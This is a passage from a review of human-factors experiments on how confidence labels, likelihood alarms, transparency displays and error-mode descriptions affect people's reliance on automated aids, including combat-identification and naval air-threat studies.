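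However, most of the shortfall had little to do with confidence. Averaged over the three experiments, participants' d′ was 1.00 below that of an ideal user of graded evidence and 0.69 below that of an ideal user of the plain verdict. They moved their cutoff in the direction the aid recommended, but only about half as far as they should have. The students in the 200-mission experiment underreacted to high confidence by a similar amount, and Neyedli and colleagues report the same underreaction in combat identification. People who give too little weight to a plain verdict such as "orange" apparently don't give it more when "99%" is added.

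Later work varied how good the aid was. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley), aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's discrimination. People came closer to ideal performance as the aid got worse. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) explains that this happens because the ideal way to use a very poor aid is to ignore it.

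Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 1994 study by Endsley and Kiris, on expert systems for future fighter aircraft, alongside these cases in which graded certainty did not improve decisions.

### Alarms with more than two levels

Experiments on likelihood alarms have had better results. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed these alarms in 1988 and found that people performed better with a four-level alarm than with an ordinary on/off alarm. Bartlett and McCarley list several other studies in which graded cues helped, including one by St. John and Manes (2002) in which a visual search aid ranked possible target locations on a five-level scale. Theirs is one of the few results to suggest that grading could also help people search a scene.

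*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, shows in detail how such alarms change behaviour. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 master's students had 15 seconds to calculate how much of each chemical to order. Meanwhile, an alarm system inspected 100 containers, 30% of which were faulty, and the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each one. They could not inspect the containers themselves. Each needless repair or missed fault lost them two points.

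Each student had an alarm with two, three or four levels, including the green "ok" light. All three systems were equally sensitive and raised 68 alerts. After a practice block, the students also learned how often each kind of alert was right.

| System | Alert | How often it was right | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | "Too high" | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | "Potentially too high" | 29% | 12 of 52 |
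| | "Too high" | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Four levels | "Potentially too high" | 18% | 1 of 34 |
| | "Probably too high" | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | "Too high" | 88% | 16 of 16 |

With two levels, students acted on slightly more than half of the alerts and had no way to know which ones to act on. With three or four, they acted on every strong alert and ignored most of the weak ones. Since they had no other information about the containers, these averages imply about 35 wrong decisions with two levels, 22 with three and 18 with four. Wiczorek and colleagues found all the differences in wrong decisions significant.

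The benefit came from fewer needless repairs. Missed faults did not fall significantly, which is a serious limitation for an alarm meant to warn of an incoming missile. A student who ignores "potentially too high" warnings will miss the real faults among them, and designers cannot prevent this just by labelling weak warnings accurately.

The advantage of the fourth level is also questionable. "Probably too high" was right exactly half the time, so acting on it was no better than ignoring it. The ideal student would have made as many errors with three levels as with four. The researchers suspect that students treated the weakest warning as another "ok", which reduced the four levels to two with a better dividing line. If so, a plain alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked equally well.

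### Which levels change the decision

The studies of likelihood alarms and icing found benefits, while those of vehicle selection and coloured dots did not. The difference that best fits this pattern is whether the confidence levels were far enough apart to change what a person should do. A simple illustration is a hypothetical operator who cannot check anything and follows the best available policy, such as accepting all advice or rejecting everything below a certain confidence level.

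| Experiment | How often each level was right | Best score without levels | Best score with levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | 89% high, 25% low | 57% | 82% |
| Wiczorek and colleagues, three levels | 88% strong alert, 29% weak | 57% | 75% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 90% high, 60% low | 75% | 75% |
| Bartlett and McCarley | From 50% to almost 100% | 93% | 93% |

The calculation assumes that there are two possible responses and that both kinds of error are equally bad. For the pilots, it also assumes that high and low ratings were equally common and leaves out the "variable" level, so the 25-point gain is only a rough estimate.

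When the icing aid showed low confidence, its advice was probably wrong, and when an alert was weak, the container was probably fine. In both cases, people could decide what to do from the level alone. In the other two experiments, even the least certain advice was at least as likely to be right as wrong, so the confidence could improve a decision only if people combined it with their own evidence. That takes more effort, and people did it badly. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite the 25% figure as a likely reason their result differed from the pilots'.

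For weapons, the dividing line will rarely be 50%, because, like the ideal operator's cutoff, it depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. If shooting a friend is nine times as bad as failing to shoot an enemy, a "hostile" label has to be right at least nine times for every time it is wrong, which puts the line at 90%. An aid with levels of 95% and 60% would then be very useful even to an operator who couldn't check, because one level is above the line and the other is below it. If the rules of engagement put the line at 50%, both levels would be above it, and that operator would make the same decision at either level. A designer needs to know how bad each kind of error is before choosing where to divide the levels.

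### Checking, comparison groups and the cost of attention

Whether confidence displays help depends less on the opportunity to check than the theory of selective checking might suggest. Graded alerts reduced errors among the students with the chemical-plant alarms, who could not check anything, but confidence labels did not help the students with the vehicle aid, who could check everything. Checking and confidence displays can still work together. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014), some participants could see the raw data behind each alert, and performance was best when people had both that access and a likelihood alarm. With an ordinary alarm, access to the data improved decisions about alerts but worsened performance on the other task. With a likelihood alarm, access did not worsen performance on the other task, presumably because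 people could save their checks for the alerts that needed them.

Differences between comparison groups explain little, because in all the main experiments, people who weren't shown case-by-case confidence still had some idea of the aid's overall reliability. The pilots in the comparison group knew the overall figure. Everyone in the dot experiments was told that the aid was right 93% of the time, and the chemical-plant students knew how often each alert was right. The students without vehicle labels were told only that the aid was "reasonably reliable", but they could learn how reliable it was from feedback on 200 missions.

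In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions about meal planning for diabetes. People answered each question alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time with one of six additional displays. In the group of 18 that saw confidence levels, accuracy rose significantly but trust did not change. The gain is hard to attribute to the confidence levels alone, because people had also seen the AI's answer and thought about the same question three times. The paper's abstract and results also differ on which other displays improved accuracy, although both list confidence levels among those that did.

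Before they saw any of these displays, the meal planners often gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. The AI was wrong in 486 of its 2,160 answers. In 203 of those cases the person had started with the right answer, and in 94 of those 203, or 46%, they abandoned it after seeing the AI's. The participants judging coloured dots had the opposite problem and followed their aid too little. A display that corrects one group could easily make the other worse. High confidence ought to make the dot-judgers defer more, but the meal planners needed a reason to keep their own answers.

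How busy people are probably matters too, but the results are mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues note that participants in the successful alarm studies had a second task, whereas their own students and those in the coloured-dot study had only one task. A busy person has more to gain from a label that shows which alerts to ignore. Wiczorek and Manzey found that likelihood alarms improved performance on the second task. The later comparison of two, three and four levels found no such improvement, although it used the same simulation.

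Participants in the two alarm studies treated the ordinary alarm differently. In the earlier study, they acted on about 70% of its alerts but only 47% of the likelihood alarm's, so the levels greatly reduced their work. In the later study, students already ignored 44% of the ordinary alarm's alerts, which left less work to remove, and the number of alerts they acted on did not differ significantly between the three systems. Levels may therefore reduce work most for conscientious operators, since those who ignore half of the alarms have already reduced their own work, though they choose which alarms to ignore at random.

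In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey let people verify alerts while working on another task, and made verification more burdensome. Likelihood alarms, which show levels of confidence, then had no advantage over ordinary ones. This goes against the prediction that showing confidence becomes more useful as people can check fewer alerts, at least until they can't check any. One explanation is that people with either type of alarm checked less once checking became too burdensome, and so had less use for a guide to what to check. An air-defence crew, with little time and no direct view of the object, is probably in a similar position.

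## Experiments on showing inputs, reasons and likely error modes

A confidence label shows how likely the aid is to be wrong but not why, so an operator who wants to check a doubtful label has to guess where to start. A display can narrow the search by adding the inputs the aid used, the weight it gave them, or the conditions in which it tends to fail. Suppose an aid has labelled a vehicle in a drone's video "hostile, 70%":

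| What the display adds | Example | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | "Used thermal camera. No friendly position reports available" | Find the missing reports by another route |
| Reasons | "Hull shape counted most, then location" | Judge whether that evidence deserves so much weight |
| Likely error mode | "Often mistakes trucks for launchers beyond 3 km" | Check the range and look for signs of a truck |

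Inputs and reasons describe the current case, but an error mode describes many past cases, so the operator has to work out whether the current one resembles them. Researchers usually call inputs and reasons "transparency" and test them together, which makes it hard to tell which helped.

### A model with three levels

Many of these experiments take their design from the three levels of transparency in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). At level 1, the display shows the aid's current state, goals and proposed action. Level 2 adds the aid's reasoning and the constraints it took into account. Level 3 adds the predicted outcome, the chance of success and any uncertainty about those projections.

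The levels mirror an older account of situation awareness by the engineer Mica Endsley, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand them and then predict what will happen next. In Endsley's account each step builds on the one before, but a transparent display can skip a level. For example, an operator with little time might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

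The model includes uncertainty only at level 3, as part of projections. That suits route planning, where the main uncertainty is about what will happen. In target recognition, the main uncertainty is about what the object is now and whether the aid had the right inputs to identify it. A designer who followed the model literally could show operators the chance that a strike will succeed without showing the chance that the target is the wrong one.

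Error modes also have no separate level, but Chen and colleagues cite a proposal by the human-factors researcher John Lee that operators should see a system's purpose, process and performance, along with its history on each. For example, an operator should know that a robot vehicle tends to be unreliable on a certain kind of terrain.

The report makes two testable predictions. More transparency should sometimes lower trust, because an operator who can see that an aid is unreliable ought to trust it less. Workload should rise with the amount there is to read, unless the display also does some of the operator's calculations or combines the information into a simple picture.

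### How a missing symbol exposes an error

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested both predictions on 193 people, mostly students. They used an earlier version of the vehicle-selection task from the 200-mission experiment, with 120 missions of up to 60 seconds each.

As before, symbols on a map marked hazards such as rain. All participants saw the aid's final score for each vehicle on each criterion. Half had a "high transparency" display, which also showed a symbol for each hazard the aid had included and the amount it had added or subtracted. The other half had a "medium transparency" display without these details.

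To see the difference, suppose a vehicle needs 30 minutes to reach the search area and a thunderstorm on its path adds 14:

| What the aid did | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated correctly | 44 | Storm symbol, 30 + 14 = 44 |
| Overlooked the storm | 30 | No symbol, 30 |
| Got the effect wrong | 40 | Storm symbol, 30 + 10 = 40 |

With medium transparency, participants had to do the sum themselves to discover that 40 was wrong. With high transparency, they could compare the 10 on the graph with the 14 on the map, or notice that a storm on the map had no symbol on the graph. This version of level 3 projected each hazard's effect as a single number, without probabilities, so participants could detect errors but could not see how uncertain each projection was.

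The researchers also randomly gave each participant an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Participants learned only that their aid was "reasonably" or "highly" reliable, not the percentage. The aid counted as reliable on a mission only if both its information and its recommendation were correct. Sometimes an error in the aid's information was too small to make its recommendation wrong, and the participant then had to accept the recommendation but report the information as inaccurate.

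To score a hit in this experiment, participants therefore had to choose the right vehicle and judge correctly whether the information was accurate. This is stricter than the usual hit rate for advice, and it favours the fuller display, which was meant to show whether the information was accurate.

| Measure | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 88% | 94% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
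| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 60.3 | 64.8 |

All of these differences were significant. Workload fell even though the screen showed more information, probably because the display did arithmetic that participants would otherwise have done in their heads. Gegoff and colleagues also credit their use of icons and graphs, since other studies have mostly explained the aid's reasoning in text.

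The prediction about trust was less well supported. People trusted the 90% aid more than the 65% aid (3.14 against 2.30 out of 5), but greater transparency did not significantly widen the gap, as it should have if it helped them match their trust to each aid's reliability. Their behaviour did improve, however. With medium transparency, they scored fewer hits with the 65% aid than with the 90% aid, but with high transparency the difference was no longer significant. Being able to verify each recommendation seems to have stopped them from dismissing the 65% aid's good advice because of its poor record.

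High transparency did not have the same effect on wrong advice. With it, people rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the 65% reliable aid, but only 65% of those from the 90% reliable aid. With medium transparency, they rejected 67% of the 90% reliable aid's wrong recommendations, so seeing the calculations did not help them catch a good aid's rare errors. Tatasciore and colleagues later described high transparency as improving rejection when reliability was low, but the original analysis found no significant overall effect of transparency on rejection and no significant interaction with reliability.

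The 90% aid could make at most 12 wrong recommendations in 120 missions. Each person's rejection rate for that aid is therefore based on very few cases, and the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

### Doubt about the environment, and a result in the other direction

Some displays note uncertainty about a particular input, such as how fog will affect a vehicle's speed. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), by Mercado and colleagues, and a 2020 study by Stowers and colleagues added such information to an aid's reasoning in experiments on managing unmanned vehicles. In the 2016 experiment, the aid offered a preferred plan and a back-up for each mission. The preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because the aid lacked outside information such as the commander's intent.

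Tatasciore and colleagues report that transparency made people more accurate in both experiments without slowing them down or adding to their workload. They also report that information about environmental uncertainty could help people accept more good advice. It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the uncertainty information, and the Army laboratory's experiments on similar tasks, described earlier, gave mixed results on this.

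A note about fog shows the operator which part of the calculation to check, but not how likely the final answer is to be wrong. If both vehicles cross the same fog, the doubt may not affect the choice between them. A confidence label such as "60%" gives the chance of error without the cause. The note and the label would complement each other if the operator had time to read both.

In another vehicle experiment, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that more transparency made people more willing to agree with the aid, less likely to reject its wrong advice and worse at telling good advice from bad. The last effect is the most worrying, because a general warning could offset the greater willingness to agree but would not help people tell which advice was wrong.

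Bhaskara also reviewed transparency studies for Australia's defence science agency and concluded that the highest level of transparency did not always give the best results. The review recommends finding out which kind of information helps in a given setting.

### Why reasons help people accept more than they help them reject

In the 200-mission experiment too, seeing the aid's reasoning helped students accept good advice but not reject bad advice. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with an aid that was 80% reliable, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. In the first of their two experiments, 73 students accepted 92% of correct advice when they could see the aid's reasoning and 88% when they could not. Their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice did not change significantly, but they became more inclined to agree with the aid.

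Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each error is. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right, the higher acceptance rate adds about three correct decisions. The reported averages imply that students rejected roughly 67% of wrong advice when they saw the reasoning and 72% when they didn't, which would mean about one fewer correct decision. That fall was not statistically significant. If it is real, the display does more good than harm only when accepting wrong advice is less than about three times as bad as rejecting right advice. For an operator deciding whether to fire, accepting wrong advice may be much more than three times as bad.

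Evidence from another kind of task is inconclusive. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an aid advised people to manoeuvre left or right. On the eight trials where its advice was wrong, people with a transparent display followed it 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for those without one. This difference could easily be due to chance. Participants followed correct advice more often than wrong advice, so they were not accepting it blindly. An exception to the pattern appears in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, which includes a study where transparency improved both acceptance and rejection.

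The pattern may arise because checking takes effort, so people do less of it when an aid is usually right. In the 2023 experiment, people made correct decisions fastest when they had both the fuller display and the more reliable aid, which suggests that they checked less. Gegoff and colleagues cannot tell whether people ignored the graph or read it but didn't understand it. To find out, they recommend tracking eye movements or hiding parts of the display until people ask for them.

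The display may also make wrong advice more convincing. When the aid overlooked a hazard, its graph showed the wrong score, and a green outline could mark the wrong vehicle as better. The only sign of the error was a missing symbol or a wrong number, and the rest of the display supported the wrong answer. A display like this makes good advice easy to confirm, because everything on the screen agrees, but finding an error still takes a careful search.

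Showing a recommendation may discourage operators from checking the calculations behind it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students each chose vehicles for 60 missions with an automated aid's recommendations and 60 without. Some also saw the aid's calculations, both with and without recommendations, and had to judge whether the calculations were accurate. With recommendations, students chose vehicles faster and more accurately, but those who saw the calculations were worse at judging them. They probably examined the calculations less closely once they had an answer to accept.

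However, removing the recommendation would not solve the problem, because the calculations significantly improved students' choices only when accompanied by one. A display that lists the evidence for and against each identity, like one the US Navy has tested, is a possible compromise because it gives the operator something to disagree with.

Displays can also let operators ask for the reasoning, on the theory that people read more carefully what they have chosen to see. Students in the first *Adaptable Automation Transparency* experiment could choose the fuller display on 50 missions. They did so 39% of the time, more often on missions they had rated as difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Twelve of the 73 never chose it. Their decisions were no better than with a fixed display, and they rated their workload higher. Asking for reasons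 adds a decision, and people do not necessarily ask when they need them most. There was also no benefit in a second experiment, which had 88 other students and a simpler procedure.

### Explanations from a dashboard or a chat

The vehicle aid adds and subtracts a few numbers, so a display can show its actual calculation. A machine-learning classifier has no such list of steps, so designers have to use a second method to estimate which inputs mattered most. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested explanations of this kind on a program that detects cyberattacks against drones.

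The study divided 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning equally into three groups. Each person judged the same 20 alerts, first alone and then with the detector's verdict. One group saw only the verdict. Another could also open a dashboard with four tools: a plot of each input's general effect, each input's contribution to this verdict, the smallest change that would reverse it, and a simulator for trying other values. The third group could put questions to a language model, which ran the same tools and summarised the results.

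The detector was wrong on six alerts. The researchers also chose alerts where its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right, including some where it was wrong with high confidence, so that people would have to use the explanations.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Dropped a wrong first judgement when the detector was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
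| Kept a right first judgement when the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations improved accuracy, but accepting every verdict would have given the right answer on 14 of the 20 alerts (70%). Most of the gain over the verdict-only group could therefore have come from people deferring more to the detector. People using the chat gave up nearly all their correct first judgements when the detector disagreed, although they had the same underlying evidence as the dashboard group. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that fluent answers make doubt less noticeable and discourage people from checking the raw data.

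The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six wrong verdicts per person and 19 people per group. The participants were not drone operators, and they were auditing after the event. A crew with seconds to act would have less opportunity to ask a chat questions and might be less inclined to dispute its answer.

Nguyen and colleagues propose making it harder for operators to agree quickly when the detector's confidence is low, for example by asking them to match its output to a trend in the data before confirming a response. Quick agreement is the right behaviour to address, but this would not have helped with the alerts on which the detector was wrong but its confidence was high.

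### Telling people when the aid fails

All these displays require the operator to find errors case by case. With a description of the aid's error modes, the operator could instead know which kinds of case to suspect. In an early experiment on this idea, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) used a task close to target recognition. Students looked at photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and decided with an aid's help whether a camouflaged soldier was present.

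The students at first expected the aid to be reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students who received the explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

An explanation can have this effect because a mistake with a known cause looks less like a sign of general incompetence. But knowing the cause does not necessarily help the person recognise the next mistake. Telling operators that the aid sometimes confuses shadows with people is useful only if they can see whether there is a shadow in the marked spot and have been told how often the aid is wrong about shadows.

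In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied what makes an AI's failures recognisable. They called the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong the error boundary. A boundary is simple if a short rule describes it, such as "wrong in fog", and complex if the rule needs several conditions, such as "wrong in fog beyond two kilometres, or at dusk if the vehicle has tracks". The more often the AI fails when the rule applies, the more consistent the boundary is. In their experiments, people learned the boundary through trial and error and worked better with the AI when the boundary was simple and consistent.

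An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an aid names the types of 100 vehicles and gets 80 right. Twenty of the vehicles are in fog. The operator has time to check 20 labels and gets 80% of those checks right.

| The aid's 20 errors | Labels the operator checks | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| All in fog | Those in fog | 96 |
| Ten in fog, ten elsewhere | Those in fog | 86 |
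| Spread evenly | Any 20 | 80 |

The aid in every row is 80% reliable, so a buyer who compared only overall accuracy would miss the difference between these aids. In the last row, checking doesn't help because the operator is no more accurate than the aid. The example assumes that the operator can see as well in fog as in clear weather, which is optimistic. If fog cut the accuracy of a check to 50%, the first aid's result would fall to 90 and the second's to 80, which is no better than accepting every label.

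People need many examples to learn such a boundary themselves, and in combat each example may be a disaster. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested an alternative, which was to give people short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Their 225 participants identified fake reviews, classified satellite images or named birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people spot the AI's failures and by encouraging them to rely on it where it was more accurate than they were.

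This is a better outcome than Dzindolet and colleagues found, probably because a description of a group shows people where to change their behaviour, whereas a general reason for mistakes only changes how they feel about the aid. However, testers have to find the groups first, and they can describe only failures they have looked for. If an aid encountered a new type of decoy, no description would mention it, and the absence of a warning might reassure the operator.

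### Correcting the wrong component

Many military systems contain several aids, so an operator who knows that something went wrong still has to work out which aid caused it. Parakh and Feigh studied this in a naval battle game, analysing data from 26 players. Each player divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another how many to use for attack. Players made one decision a minute, with 30 seconds for each, and saw the final score after up to seven minutes.

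The defensive advice was more damaging than the attack advice. It tended to recommend sending several aircraft at once as soon as the enemy arrived, but players who launched defenders later and more gradually generally scored higher. The timing of attacks mattered less. After losing, though, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late in the next game but kept the same defensive strategy. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser.

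The analysis infers blame from what the players did, so they may instead have been holding back aircraft out of general caution. Either way, they changed something that had little to do with the loss. Half of them had seen a confidence score from each adviser, but the analysis combined their results with those of the players who had not, so it does not show whether the scores helped.

An operator of a targeting system could easily make the same mistake. After a strike based on an outdated database entry, like the one for the headquarters in the earlier example, the operator may start to doubt the image classifier and keep trusting the database. A display that shows the source and date of each part of the recommendation would make this less likely. A review after the mission could trace the error to its cause, which a score at the end of a game did not do.

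### What to teach beforehand and what to show during the mission

The experiments on vehicle selection already combined teaching with display. In the 2023 study, all participants learned in training that the aid could overlook a hazard or miscalculate its effect. The fuller display let its users see whether the aid had done so on a particular mission. It brought benefits even though participants already knew the error modes, so teaching those modes does not replace showing the inputs.

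Operators also need training on the display itself. In the first *Adaptable Automation Transparency* experiment, the fuller display significantly increased acceptance of correct advice only among students who had already completed another block of missions. These students had watched about 45 minutes of training videos before their first block, but apparently still needed practice. A crew that first sees a detailed explanation in an emergency may get little from it.

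| Subject | Teach before the mission | Show during it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness in certain conditions | The rule, and how often the aid fails when it applies | Whether the conditions apply to this object |
| Missing inputs | Which sources the aid never uses | Which source is absent or out of date now |
| Reasoning | How to find an overlooked factor | The factors the aid used in this case |
| Several aids in one system | What each one does and how it fails | Which one supplied the doubtful part |

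Time pressure strengthens the case for teaching operators as much as possible in advance. In *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, Lehman (2019) found that explanations affected neither operators' trust in an aid nor how often they handed it a task. Lehman suggests the main task may have been too demanding for operators to use anything beyond the aid's recommendation.

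The best place for a warning also depends on how often it changes. If dust reduces an aid's accuracy and the air is dusty all day, the warning belongs in the briefing, because a permanent one on the display would take up space without showing which labels are more likely to be wrong. If dust hides only some vehicles, the display has to mark them, because a briefing can't identify them in advance. A software update can make the briefing wrong. The new version may be more accurate overall but fail in conditions where the old one was safe, and crews would keep checking the old weak points until someone tested the new version and taught them its error modes.

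## Experiments on combat identification and target recognition

Most of the experiments described so far involved chemical plants, vehicle routes or coloured dots. In a smaller group, closer to the military task, a person decides whether a figure or an aircraft is friendly or hostile with the help of an aid that may be wrong. Several of these experiments tested soldiers, but only a few compared a display that showed uncertainty with one that did not. The rest are useful mainly for showing how people use an imperfect identification aid.

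### Rifle-mounted aids

Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) ran an early laboratory study prompted by the rifle interrogator, which returns only "friend" or "unknown". They asked 91 college students to look for a camouflaged soldier in 226 photographs. Some students worked alone, and others had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. At every level of reliability, students followed wrong advice more often than they rejected right advice. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiment with coloured dots, rejecting right advice was the more common error. One possible reason for the difference is that a camouflaged soldier is easy to overlook, so students who saw nothing could not be sure that nothing was there.

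In Kogler's experiment on a firing range, twelve US military police soldiers fired live rounds at pop-up targets with a rifle that carried the simulated interrogator, while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. The aid was 100% or 60% reliable. The reported statistics imply a third condition, presumably with no aid.

Both the goggles and the aid's reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot at. Reliability seems to have mattered more, since the test statistics imply that it accounted for about 78% of the variation left after removing the other effects, compared with 43% for the goggles. The two also interacted, probably because soldiers don't need to see a target well when a perfect aid identifies it as a friend. When the aid fails to recognise two friends in five, soldiers have to rely on their eyesight, so dark goggles do more harm.

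Neither factor significantly changed how many threats the soldiers failed to shoot, and the aid made no practical difference to their reaction times. Twelve soldiers are too few to rule out a moderate increase in either. The aid also made only one kind of error and never labelled a threat as a friend, so the soldiers had no reason to hold fire on one. An aid that sometimes made that error could produce quite different results.

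### Telling the shooter how much "unknown" means

The interrogator gave the same two answers whether it was 60% or 100% reliable, so a soldier could not tell from the answer alone how strongly "unknown" indicated an enemy. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises a series of Canadian experiments on whether it helps soldiers to know this.

The researchers first needed a way to measure reliance. They compared a shooter's bias towards firing with the bias that would be ideal for that aid. The formula for the ideal cutoff gives these results for a shooter with a d′ of 1.5, counting only targets that return "unknown":

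| "Unknown" results that are enemies | Shooting a friend, compared with missing an enemy | Ideal c | Enemies shot | Friends shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | Equally bad | −0.46 | 89% | 39% |
| 80% | Equally bad | −0.92 | 95% | 57% |
| 67% | Nine times as bad | 1.00 | 40% | 4% |
| 80% | Nine times as bad | 0.54 | 58% | 10% |

A shooter who responds to every "unknown" in the same way will therefore rely too much on one aid or too little on another. The table also shows that "appropriate reliance" can have unpleasant results. If an experiment treats the two errors as equally bad, the ideal shooter fires at more than half of the friends that the better aid labels "unknown".

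Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested 24 people in a simulated combat task with aids that differed in reliability, and told half of them how reliable each aid was. According to Bryant, people struggled to estimate reliability from experience. Those who knew the true figure trusted and relied on the aid more appropriately. This is the clearest evidence from a combat-identification task that disclosing reliability improves decisions, but the figure was each aid's overall reliability, not the chance of error for each target.

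The experiment also measured what people believed about the aid's reliability and how much they trusted it. Belief was correlated with trust, and trust with reliance, but belief and reliance were not highly correlated. Bryant takes this to mean that belief affects reliance through trust. Correlations among so few people can't establish causation, but they are a reason not to assume that an operator who can state an aid's error rate will act on it.

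A further experiment tested whether differences between the simulated aid and real prototypes mattered, by varying how the shooter activated the aid and the form of its output. These changes affected people's trust in the aid but generally not their reliance on it. Laboratory measures of reliance may therefore carry over to real equipment better than ratings of trust.

Telling soldiers a single reliability figure before a mission helps only while the figure stays accurate, and the chance that an "unknown" is a threat changes with the mix of friends and threats. A display could update the figure, and the Canadian group tested two designs. One used a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, and the other showed reliability as a continuous proportion. The group also varied whether reliability appeared with the identification or separately.

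People told enemies from friends more accurately with the degrading graphic, and relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability with identity. But Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) report in a fuller account that when people saw still scenes only briefly, the graphic had an advantage only at lower levels of reliability.

Both formats carried the same information, so sensitivity was probably better with one because it was easier to read, which left more attention for the target. This agrees with Finger and Bisantz's results for degraded icons. The comparison helps a designer choose a format, but the disclosure experiment is stronger evidence for showing reliability at all, because it included people who did not have that information.

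### Errors that disclosure does not fix

Knowing about an error helps only if the shooter can do something about it. Canadian defence researchers also had people engage targets in a first-person simulation with either an interrogator or a display of friendly positions. Both aids improved performance, and neither was better than the other. When the researchers delayed the position updates by ten seconds, the display became much less useful, and knowing about the delay made no difference.

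The contrast with the disclosure experiment makes sense, because someone who knows that "unknown" means an enemy 67% of the time can adjust the threshold for firing, but knowing that a symbol is ten seconds old doesn't tell them where the friend is now. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 metres, and a running soldier may cover 40. A ring around the symbol showing how far the friend could have moved might help more than a warning about the delay, but in close country it could cover every figure in view.

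The effect of uncertainty about appearance depends on whether it concerns friends or enemies. In another experiment that Bryant summarises, people had to shoot only enemies, who differed from friends in uniform, equipment and the result from an identification system. When friends might have a conspicuous feature that normally marked an enemy, people shot more friends. When the features of enemies became uncertain, people shot fewer enemies but no more friends. A specific notice, such as "allied troops here carry the enemy's usual rifle", would warn soldiers of the more dangerous mistake, shooting friends, whereas a general notice that "identification is uncertain" would not distinguish between the two situations.

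General warnings can also change behaviour without improving it. Twenty-eight Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and met 48 contacts in four equal blocks. A short text before each block affected whether they expected a threat. When they did, they reported more contacts as hostile. They did not identify significantly more of the contacts that really were hostile, and the increase in false alarms was only marginally significant. Displaying an aid's suspicions could have a similar effect if operators treat them as a general warning of danger rather than as evidence about one object.

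### Command rooms and cockpits

A team in a ship's operations room may have minutes to assess a track using several kinds of evidence. After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its prototype display showed the evidence for and against each possible identity of a track, and the assumptions each identity would require.

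Listing the evidence for and against an identification gives an operator different information from a confidence label. In an invented example, a display might show that an aircraft is approaching and has not answered radio calls, which suggests it is hostile. The display might also show evidence against this, such as a civil transponder code and a position inside an airline route. An officer who saw only "hostile, 60%" would not know that another radio call could resolve some of the uncertainty.

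Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype on eight expert Navy teams in demanding simulated scenarios. Each team used its normal system, either alone or with the prototype added. With the prototype, teams communicated less to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. These were experienced crews doing their own job, so the result deserves more weight than a result from eight teams usually would. However, the prototype also included several other displays, such as a track's history, so the comparison does not show how much the list of evidence contributed.

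Riveiro and colleagues (2014) tested displayed uncertainty more directly with the air-threat prototype described earlier. In a related experiment, fighter pilots classified objects using three versions of a display. The first showed text about the object, the second added the aid's suggested class, and the third also graphed the sensor values with their uncertain history. Pilots classified the most objects correctly and trusted the aid most with the third version, but they also reported slightly more workload. They took longer with both aided versions than with the text-only version. Their confidence in their decisions did not change.

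Students in the vehicle-selection experiments worked faster when the aid displayed its reasoning, probably because the display did arithmetic for them. The graphs shown to pilots probably gave them more to interpret without saving them any work. An operator can spare the extra time while an object is still far off, but perhaps not during a 15-second veto window.

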